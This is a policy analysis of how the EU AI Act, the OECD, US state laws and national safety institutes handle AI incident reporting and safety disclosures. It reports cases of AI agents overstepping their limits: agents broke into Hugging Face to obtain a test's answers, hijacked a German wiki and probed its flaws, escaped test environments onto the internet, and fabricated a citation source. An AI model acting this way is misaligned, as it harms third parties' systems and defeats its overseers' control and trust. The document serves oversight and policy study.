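Whether an event counts as an incident can also depend on where the people affected live. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a national healthcare database in Australia, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. If the breach violated patients' privacy, it was an incident under the OECD's definition wherever they lived. The Act's clause on fundamental rights refers only to EU law, which does not normally protect patients in Australia, so the breach would have to qualify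 under one of the other clauses.

The OECD defines serious incidents and leaves each country to decide how much harm is serious. This made the definition easier for governments to accept, but two countries can both follow it and count different events.

### Reporting to the AI Office

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must include possible corrective measures, and the Commission does not treat it as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

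The Act does not define undue delay in days, but the Code of Practice does, with deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

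Deadlines for the initial report run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must update the report at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

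It is sensible for a company to file a brief first report and send the details later, because during an emergency it should focus on stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recommend the same sequence to American lawmakers when a full report would interfere with the emergency response.

The five-day deadline covers events that are not on the Act's own list of harms. For example, a hacker who uses a model to break into a company may do little property damage, but the Code can require the model's provider to report the break-in. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that it does not have to report such an event. OpenAI would find that argument hard to make because it has signed the whole Code.

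Smaller cases are much less clear. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that no deadline in the Code clearly applies to such a case.

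News reports disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. A Commission spokesman confirmed in early September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and both ABC Color and The Next Web understood him to mean the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The accounts may conflict because the spokesman was referring to OpenAI's earlier report on Hugging Face. He declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline.

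The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems, a public software package registry that its agents had targeted in May. Outside researchers claim that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim. Euractiv suspects that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. The wording allows a narrow reading, and a company that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to prefer one.

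Outside researchers exposed both cases. The deadlines run from when the provider learns of an incident, so poor monitoring can delay a report indefinitely. The duty to keep track of incidents limits this problem, since a provider that never looks for them is not complying. Checking past records can also uncover incidents. Anthropic went through more than 140,000 of its past test runs and found three break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

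The AI Office has opened channels for other people to report problems, but these don't fit the researchers who found the wiki. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two, besides the complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model:

- The general complaints tool is open to anyone, but it excludes the duties of model providers, including the duty to report incidents.
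- The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider.

None of these channels suits an outside researcher or the owner of a hijacked website well. They might write to the Office, or use the general tool by presenting the agents as an AI system that OpenAI built on its own model. A channel for outside discoveries would be an easy improvement, since outsiders made the discoveries in 2026.

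### The OECD's monitor and its common form

The OECD runs the AI Incidents Monitor, an online database of incidents and hazards reported by reputable news outlets, updated as they publish. It does not depend on companies being honest and covers countries that have no reporting law, but it misses whatever journalists miss. The agents left the German wiki in early July and the first news reports appeared about two months later, so nobody could have learned of the incident from a news-based database in between.

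In 2025 the OECD added a standard form for incident reports, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing databases and classification schemes and kept 29. Ten of those appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. Seven are mandatory:

1. a title
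2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system was involved, for example as the direct cause or through human error
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity, from hazard to disaster
7. type of harm

The AI system's name and version, the developer's name, the date and the country are all optional. This makes sense for a form open to anyone, because a victim may not know which model caused the harm. But a regulator would need all of these details, and the OECD expects some authorities to make more questions mandatory. In 2025 the OECD planned to let the public use the form to submit reports to the monitor, which would make the monitor less dependent on the news.

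Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In its draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) aims to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The guidance explicitly excludes Article 55, which covers the most advanced models, as the law firm Freshfields also points out. For those models, the EU has its own form and deadlines and has made no similar commitment to follow the OECD.

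Aligning the EU and OECD forms would be fairly easy. Officials from the Commission, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute were among the four co-chairs of the expert group that oversaw the OECD's form, so people who know both schemes have already worked together. The Commission could keep its longer form and publish a table matching its fields to the OECD's 29 questions. A provider could then fill in the EU's form and produce an OECD report from it, with confidential details removed.

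### What the national institutes do

No institute in the Network appears to have a legal duty to receive incident reports. A company may brief an institute after an incident, and the institute can then try to reproduce the behaviour, check whether other models do the same and advise its government. It can do little if the company won't share its records. The Budget that funded Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit did not oblige companies to report incidents to the unit.

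State laws require American companies to report incidents, but the reports don't go to the national centre. Arnold and Llerena found that the laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories they list require actual harm, and one of these applies only when there are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Some of the state laws also restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, so federal testers could miss what a state agency already knows.

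A safety institute's lack of regulatory power could even be useful for incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how a system run by a regulator differs from one run by another government agency. American pilots report near misses to NASA because it can't take away their licences. A safety institute could receive reports from AI companies in a similar way. The AI Office would have to accept not seeing every report, or seeing some only after the institute had removed the company's name.

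### The Hugging Face case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to its report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

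OpenAI also notified the Commission, which confirmed this on 23 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials later said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public. The five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, counted from 20 July, ended on 25 July, so OpenAI met it. If the five days were counted from the end of the attack, the deadline would have been 18 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

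The table applies each reporting system to the case.

| System | Does the event count? | Whom OpenAI must tell, and when | Who can investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the test | The AI Office, within 5 days of learning of it | The AI Office, with information requests and evaluations |
| OECD | Yes, as an incident, but perhaps not a serious one | Nobody | Nobody, although the monitor can record news coverage |
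| US state laws | Arguably not | State authorities, if it counts | State authorities, starting from a very short report |
| National institutes | No common rule | Nobody | An institute that OpenAI agrees to help |

Under the OECD's definitions, the attack harmed property, because they count financial and reputational damage to organisations as harm to property. They also cover harm during development, so the attack counts even though OpenAI was still testing the agents. It is less clear whether the harm was serious. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, but that the attack did not affect its customers' other models and datasets. The event was arguably also a serious hazard, since agents that can do this could plausibly break into a hospital or a power company.

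The American state laws come closest to covering the case. Their fourth category requires no injury or damage, and applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the case may meet some of these conditions but doubt it meets all of them, particularly the last. They also object to the rule's design, because a company often can't know whether an agent was deceptive until after an investigation, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

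The main difficulty in the EU is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). OpenAI could say that it planned a closed test and that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Commission could answer that the test stopped being closed once the agents reached another company's systems, and that the agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, not only on the unreleased model.

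The Commission has the better argument on reporting, at least in this case. A duty to report harm to outsiders would be little use if a company could avoid it by classifying the failed experiment as research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also argues that the Act made this incident reportable, but warns that it may not cover future ones. An escape that involved only an unreleased model would be harder to bring under the Act, and companies usually test their most capable models before release. MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should amend the Act.

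Reporting an incident does not establish what caused it. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know in July, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how hard it was to stop them. Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office sent its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests to leading providers cover, among other things, whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Commission has not announced any breach of the Act.

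METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation in August. It has no legal power over OpenAI, so an investigation like this depends on the company's cooperation. The AI Office can demand documents under threat of a fine, so it is better placed to find what a company would prefer to leave out. METR could publish within weeks, while the Office must keep most of what it learns confidential. The public will probably learn the technical lessons from METR or from OpenAI itself, and the Office's requests will mainly help decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

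### When the tester is involved

In August 2026 the British institute reported that models had acted without permission on the live internet during its own tests. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to report serious incidents, and an institute does not become the provider by testing the model. The British institute is also part of a government outside the EU, so the AI Office cannot realistically order it to explain what happened.

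The provider may not know that an incident has happened. If an institute runs the model on its own computers or keeps its prompts secret, only the institute can see that an agent has escaped its test environment. The Code's deadline starts when the provider learns of the incident, so it would not start until the institute told the provider. An access agreement should therefore require the institute to tell the provider about an escape immediately, even if it withholds the prompts.

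The institute should also tell the owner of any affected system, so that the owner can check for damage and fix the vulnerability. It should do this without waiting for anyone to decide whether the event meets a legal definition.

The AI Office could be in the same position. Suppose one of its contractors evaluates a model under Article 92 and the model escapes onto the internet. The contractor would tell the Office, and the provider might also have to send it a report after learning of the escape. The Office would then be investigating a failure for which it was partly responsible, because it had ordered the test. It could ask the scientific panel to examine the case. However, the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out such evaluations, and any who had worked on the test would have to stand aside.

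Aviation avoids this problem by giving accident investigations to a body that neither flies aircraft nor regulates airlines. Britain's new security unit could investigate AI incidents in the same way if it is independent of the institute. If the two share managers or staff, a company whose model the institute has tested could reasonably doubt the investigation's findings.

The British institute deserves some credit for publishing its report on the episode, since it had no obvious duty to do so. Specialists in testing dangerous models had trouble containing them, as the companies did. This suggests that the problem goes beyond carelessness at one or two firms, though it doesn't excuse weak containment at any of them.

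### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that nobody intended or authorised. Employees can flag such behaviour, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the process is meant to speed up disclosure, even if OpenAI can't yet fully explain the behaviour. A case like the Hugging Face one would fall into a category for complex investigations that involve third parties.

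OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case from October 2025, a model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then cited that file. The Indian Express describes a case from April 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work only with local files put some of those files on the public internet to share with each other. Neither case had an obvious victim, and they would probably not count as serious incidents under the AI Act's definition. The OECD could class them as hazards if similar behaviour could plausibly cause harm.

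The framework therefore fills a gap in what companies disclose. Developers and testers elsewhere can look for the disclosed behaviour in their own models before it does damage. The AI Office can also compare OpenAI's public disclosures with the reports it has received and ask about any differences.

But OpenAI still chooses what to publish. It said it did not disclose the German wiki episode because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the new framework, an employee could flag such a case, but the safety teams could still decide against publishing it. OpenAI described the first six reports as incomplete and warned that they don't show how often misalignment occurs, so they aren't a sound basis for comparing OpenAI with a competitor that publishes nothing.

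A company that discloses more can easily look worse than one that discloses less. Arnold and Llerena make this point about voluntary reporting in general, and the risk of looking worse may limit how far other companies follow OpenAI's example. Common criteria would help, since every company would then have to explain the same kinds of event. OpenAI says it wants to develop such criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

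That last plan could add another channel. For an incident like the one involving Hugging Face, OpenAI might send one report to the AI Office, another to Washington and a third to a US state, and publish a fourth. The recipients need different details, so some repetition is justified. But if each recipient sets its own definitions and deadlines, OpenAI's staff will spend the first days of an emergency working out which rules apply. OpenAI could reduce the work by keeping one internal record for each incident, with the date, model version, severity and type of harm, and drawing every report from it.

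### Singapore's pilot proposal

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot on incident reporting at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he wants to test this before considering a wider framework. Participation would be voluntary, according to CNA.

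Wong mainly argued that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses that use the models also see failures. Many are near misses that no existing rule requires anyone to report. He compared the pilot project with aviation, where investigators study near misses and airlines elsewhere learn from them.

The pilot would fill two gaps if it worked as he described. It would collect near misses from users, who have no duty to report under Article 55 and no part in OpenAI's framework. It would also give governments a private way to exchange what they collect. The OECD's monitor is public, so a government is unlikely to use it to describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit. The AI Office can keep reports secret, but it can share confidential ones abroad only under Article 78's restrictive terms.

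Agreeing on new categories would mostly repeat the OECD's work. Its form already has a severity scale that begins with hazards, a list of harms and a question about the reporter's connection to the incident. Singapore belongs to the partnership that approved the form, and an official from its media and technology regulator contributed to the form. Wong said that countries should build on existing efforts, but the press accounts mention him naming only a Singapore-led agreement on research priorities and a UN scientific panel. The OECD's form would be a better starting point for a pilot on incidents.

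Participants should require each report to include the model's name, the date and the country whenever the reporter knows them. Each incident also needs a reference number that every participant uses, since a hospital, its government and the developer might all report the same failure, and readers could mistake their reports for a pattern of failures. Companies and governments would also want to know in advance whether a regulator may see what they submit. The threat of a fine would discourage them from reporting candidly, but if the AI Office can never see near-miss reports, it may miss an early warning about a model already on the EU market. One solution would be to share the technical lesson with the Office immediately and withhold the company's name unless someone is in danger.

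## Collecting safety reports from companies

Companies also report to the OECD and the AI Office on how they manage risk, even when no incident has occurred. The OECD uses the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary public questionnaire mostly about an organisation's practices. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a safety framework, which sets out their rules for handling serious risks, and a report on each of their models with systemic risk. The national institutes don't collect either set of documents, but companies can mention the institutes' tests in both.

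| | Hiroshima reporting framework | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations that develop or use advanced AI, if their country is eligible | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk |
| Subject | The organisation's practices | The company's rules and each model |
| Timing | Every 12 months | A yearly review of the rules, and a report on each model by its release |
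| Readers | Anyone | The AI Office, and the public if the company publishes a summary |
| Checking | The OECD checks that the answers are complete and the links work | The AI Office can ask questions and test the model |
| False or missing answer | Removal from the OECD's list | A formal request for information and possibly a fine |

### What the OECD asks

The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 began at its 2023 summit. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. The OECD then developed the questionnaire to monitor how companies apply the code (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

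The first version, launched in February 2025, had 39 mostly open questions, which companies could answer as briefly or as fully as they liked. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, has 31 numbered questions, but many have lettered follow-ups, so the form is not much shorter. Most questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. The OECD also marks which questions suit model developers, companies that build applications and organisations that only use AI. According to the OECD (2026), the simpler format is meant particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

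The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version, had no question specifically about AI agents. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies can report whether they limit an agent's tools, log its actions and let a person interrupt it. They must also explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable. If outsiders carry out red teaming (attacking a model as an adversary would), the company reports whether a national safety institute took part. Version 2.0 also drops the first version's references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

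The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participating companies to answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full and can privately ask for more information. Its staff check that each company is based in an eligible country but do not assess whether its answers are true.

The OECD may remove a company from its list for missing the yearly report, ignoring a request for more information, knowingly giving inaccurate answers or acting against what it reported. Since the OECD doesn't check the substance of the reports, someone such as a journalist or a former employee would usually have to expose a false answer before the OECD could act on it. Removal is also a mild penalty. The OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or a certificate, so a removed company can go on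 selling its products.

### What the companies reported

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025, and Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 available by late November. Japanese organisations submitted nine of them and American ones seven. Germany and Canada accounted for two apiece, while South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had a single report each. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Amazon's at 23 pages and the Japanese firm ABEJA's at 10.

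These reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. Many companies described red teaming and safety tests, including tests for dangerous abilities, but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers usually could not tell how well the tests worked or what they found. Most companies did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

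Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than they had the resources to provide. Those developers often linked to their own policies and model documentation, which they can change later without updating their OECD report. The review's findings are unflattering to large companies, although its publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

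The OECD received another 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. Reports came in faster than in 2025, but some of the 31 may be yearly updates from organisations that had reported before. More than 50 organisations had pledged by the end of May to use version 2.0, so at least 20 of them had not reported by the end of September. The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September for its next analysis, then invited reports until 15 January 2027.

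The organisations that pledged to report include OpenAI, the Paris public transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School. Reports from such a broad group can show how AI users manage risk, but averaging them would reveal little about the developers of the most capable models.

The results on agents are the most informative so far. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 describe how agents fit into their wider risk management. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. Some of the other 18 may also do this without mentioning it. Testing the model alone would have missed much of the danger in the Hugging Face attack, because the harm depended on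 what the agents could reach.

The tick boxes make it easier to count practices, but not to judge them. For example, a company could honestly tick the box for isolating its test network from the outside and still lose control of an agent because the isolation has a flaw. The box doesn't show when someone last checked the isolation or whether an agent has ever got out.

An industry post published by the OECD compares these reports with the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions, which governments can aggregate and compare. However, the OECD doesn't verify what companies report, whereas banks have outside auditors and regulators who can punish false statements. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of their answers an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what they found, but Version 2.0 has no field for this.

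### What the AI Office receives

The Code's chapter covers the most dangerous abilities of particular models. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company explains in its safety framework how it will test for these risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level.

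The company also has to name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The OECD's form covers this with boxes for the board, executives and other bodies, and a question about who has final responsibility. A company that has met the Code's requirement could therefore easily complete this part of the OECD's form, but ticking the box for the board would not satisfy the Code.

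According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must review their risk assessment at least every 12 months and give the AI Office a model report before a model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include any reports the company has from independent evaluators. The company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

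The reports are mostly confidential. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if this helps assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive details. The Code's separate transparency chapter covers more routine model documentation, which signatories send to the AI Office only on request, according to the European Commission (2025).

A company does not need the AI Office to approve its model report before releasing the model. The Office has a small safety staff, so it will probably read some reports closely and others only when a problem arises. If it doubts a report, it can make a legal demand for documents, and a misleading reply can lead to a fine. The think tank interface (2025) describes the Code as a compliance tool for the AI Act, a role that the G7's Hiroshima principles do not have.

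### Which developers take part

The table shows what the leading developers have promised. The 2025 pledges come from Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025), and the version 2.0 pledges come from the OECD's launch announcement. The last column gives the position in August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply.

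| Company | OECD pledge, 2025 | OECD pledge, version 2.0 | Code's Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not listed | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Not listed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Not listed | Yes | Signed |
| Cohere | Not listed | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Not listed | Not listed | Signed |
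| Meta | Not listed | Not listed | Refused |

The AI Office's channel currently covers more of the leading developers than the OECD's does. These developers have a stronger reason to sign the Code than to report to the OECD, since they must comply with the AI Act anyway. However, a pledge is weaker evidence than a published report, and Anthropic and Google may still report under version 2.0, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

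xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole Code in July 2025. The French law firm UGGC Avocats notes in *AI Act* (2025) that the Commission announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. Meta still has to assess and reduce the risks of any model in the Act's most demanding class, but the AI Office may have to ask for information that a signatory would send automatically.

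Chinese developers are also missing from the OECD's channel, but because they are ineligible. Only organisations based in OECD countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI or in places that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI can report, and China is in none of these groups. The OECD's reports are therefore little help in comparing Chinese and American safety practices. The AI Act, however, applies to Chinese models on the EU market.

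### One subject in both channels: cyber misuse

A hypothetical example shows how much of this work overlaps. A company is about to release a model that could help hackers, and it tests whether the model can break into a simulated corporate network. Under its safety framework, the company will offer the model's full hacking abilities only to vetted customers if the model succeeds in at least 20 percent of attempts. The model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18 percent. If the attempts are independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 29 percent.

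The next table shows what the company would write in each channel. Duplication is true when the company writes the same facts twice, and only apparent when the questions cover the same subject but need different answers.

| Subject | In the OECD's questionnaire | In the Code's documents | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A ticked box for cyberattack thresholds and a paragraph on how the company sets them | Framework: the 20 percent rule and the restrictions that follow | True for the general explanation |
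| Test method | Ticked boxes for red teaming and benchmarks | Model report: the simulated network, the tools and the 50 attempts | Apparent |
| Result | A link to published results, if there are any | Model report: 18 percent and the margin of error | Apparent |
| Release decision | Who decides and what evidence they need | Framework: the same procedure. Model report: the reasons for releasing this model | True for the procedure, apparent for the reasons |
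| Monitoring after release | Ticked boxes and a general description | Framework: the general approach. Model report: plans for this model | True for the general approach |
| The company's own security | Detailed answers on access controls, encryption and staff vetting | Measures to protect the model from theft | True for protecting the model, but no overlap with the hacking test |
| National institute's test | Yes or no | The institute's report, if the company has it | Apparent |

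A company can reuse most of its general explanations. The easiest method is to write the safety framework first, remove anything that would help an attacker, and copy the rest into the OECD's form. The company couldn't copy the OECD form into the framework instead, because the OECD asks companies to leave out confidential data and the AI Office needs some of it.

The company's answers to the OECD would be the same whether the model succeeded in 2 attempts or 40, because the company's practices would not have changed. Customers can use those answers to choose between suppliers, but not to learn about the risks of this particular model. A report published in June 2026 can also remain the company's latest until June 2027, even if the company releases several models in between.

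Suppose a national institute now runs the same test with better tools, and the model succeeds in 14 of 50 attempts, or 28 percent. The difference from 18 percent could be due to chance, but the company can no longer be confident that its model is below the threshold. The company should add the institute's result to its model report and probably apply the restrictions.

Besides a second test result, an AI safety institute provides testers who did not build the model and do not profit from its release. It may also have run the same test on competitors' models and learned from its government's security services what real attackers are trying to do. The company could not have supplied any of this itself. In the OECD's questionnaire, the institute's work would appear only as a "yes" answer.

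### The complaint about repeated reporting

Companies object to explaining themselves repeatedly in slightly different terms. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman, the chief ethical and humane use officer at Salesforce, a participating software company, argues that fragmented regulation is a major obstacle to responsible use of AI and that different definitions of risk and transparency create "compliance headaches". A common framework would let companies describe their practices in the same terms everywhere.

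Salesforce was one of the first companies to report to the OECD and helped develop version 2.0, so it has an interest in the framework's success. Its complaint is still reasonable, but the OECD form it proposes as a solution does not replace any legal duty. A company that completes the form must still send the AI Office everything the Code requires. Unless regulators start accepting OECD answers, the voluntary form adds to companies' reporting work instead of simplifying it.

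The strongest reply to the complaint is that the two channels serve different readers. The AI Office needs to know exactly how a safeguard fails, which the company cannot safely publish. Customers, researchers and competitors have no right to see the confidential reports, and would know less about the company without the public one. Bogen and colleagues likewise treat internal documentation and public disclosure as separate activities. In interviews the OECD published with 11 of the first 19 participants, companies described five audiences for their public reports, including international bodies and policymakers.

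This reply depends on people reading the public reports. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the share among all AI professionals could be quite different. If few customers read the reports, companies have a better case for calling them a burden. Governments and large customers could change this by considering the reports when they buy AI products, as Bogen and colleagues propose.

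Nobody has good figures for how much time and money companies spend on reporting. The OECD estimated during the pilot that the form takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. Legal review could make it take much longer. Version 2.0 includes an optional question about staff time and yearly expenses, which could provide better evidence if enough companies answer it.

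### A mapping or a single form

Neither the OECD nor the Commission appears to have published a formal mapping between the questionnaire and the EU's rules. *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a post on the Commission's community discussion platform Futurium, presents the framework as a complement to regulation but does not match individual requirements. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' existing practices with a draft of the Code but does not cover the OECD's questions.

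The closest substitute comes from CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit. *Bridging frameworks* (2026), a guest post by its staff on the OECD's AI website, reports that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 concern subjects that the AI Act or the Code covers, and that 58 percent of those align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements. That is about 46 percent of all questions (0.80 × 0.58). Another 34 percent concern a subject in the EU rules but don't align with the requirements, and 20 percent have no EU counterpart.

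By this count, a company could reuse some of its EU material for nearly half of the form. If every question took equally long and copying took no time, this would save less than two of the four hours the OECD estimates the form takes. The saving might be larger for a company whose lawyers review every sentence, or smaller because "partly" aligned answers still need rewriting. Either way, the OECD form is probably a small part of a large developer's reporting work, most of which goes into testing each model and documenting the results.

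A single form would still have advantages. Companies would use one set of definitions and be less likely to contradict themselves by accident. Regulators outside the EU could ask for the same information without designing their own form, and researchers could compare more companies.

It would also make both channels less useful. Companies would leave out the test results and weaknesses that the AI Office most needs if the form were public, and customers and researchers would lose a source of information if it were confidential. A form with public and confidential parts would avoid this, but companies might write even their public answers more cautiously if a regulator could use them as evidence. RATP and other users of AI would also have to skip long sections about training models.

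A common form would also be hard to update. A single OECD government could block a question that the EU considered essential, and the AI Office would need new questions whenever models gained new dangerous abilities. Keeping two forms and publishing an official table of matching questions would avoid these problems and still save companies most of the repeated writing. CeSIA has already done much of the preparatory work, but the Commission would have to confirm which answers it accepts before companies could rely on the table.

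## Choosing the arrangements that hold the division together

Someone would need to keep an official table of matching questions up to date, along with shared test settings, warnings about dangerous findings and common reference numbers for incidents. So the institutes, the AI Office and the OECD need an arrangement that lasts longer than one meeting or one joint test. In late 2026 they have a network without powers and a collection of bilateral agreements, most of which commit the governments to fairly little.

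### What the existing agreements promise

The UK has been the Network's Coordinator since December 2025. The UK government described the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI around the world, and Adam Beaumont, then the British institute's interim director, said it would focus on supporting partners. The announcement mentions no power to decide who tests which model, to admit members or to make one member show its results to another. The UK can presumably propose agendas and circulate drafts, which gives it some influence, but it has no obvious way to deal with a member that ignores it.

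Individual governments have promised each other more, at least in a few cases.

| Arrangement | What the parties have committed to |
|---|---|
| The Network's ten members | Exchanging knowledge about measuring AI and working towards common practice |
| UK and US, April 2024 | Joint tests and shared access to models |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | Sharing research findings and information on what the most advanced models can do |
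| UK and Canada, October 2026 | Using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports and working towards shared standards |
| UK and Norway, November 2026 | Exploring how to share good testing practice and knowledge of risks |
| AI Office and Singapore | Sharing knowledge |
| AI Office and the US centre | Technical dialogue, with no announced duty to share results |
| EU and UK | Nothing specific yet, although the Digital Partnership planned for 2027 "could cover" AI security and safety |

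None of these governments has announced a duty to pass on a finding about a specific model by a fixed date. The British agreement with the US comes closest, because two institutes that test a model together both see the results. But it did not stop the White House from reportedly asking companies to delay British tests. An agreement between two institutes does not bind the companies or, in practice, the rest of either government.

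The AI Office's ties with the Americans were always looser. *Looking ahead*, the Oxford brief of March 2025, attributes the difference to political decisions rather than scientific assessments. It notes that the UK and the US had just declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which many EU countries signed.

France takes part in the Network twice, through INESIA and through the AI Office, which represents all 27 EU countries. The EU seat is useful to countries without their own, such as Germany and Italy, and *Safer together* suggests it as a model for other regions where several countries might share one institute. France's double presence does little harm as long as the Network only exchanges methods. It would matter more if members began to vote or split costs by the size of their economies, since France would count in both seats. One advantage of the double presence is that the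 AI Office can probably work more closely with INESIA than with the institute in London, because Article 78 restricts what the Office may send to bodies outside the EU.

### The Oxford brief's four levels

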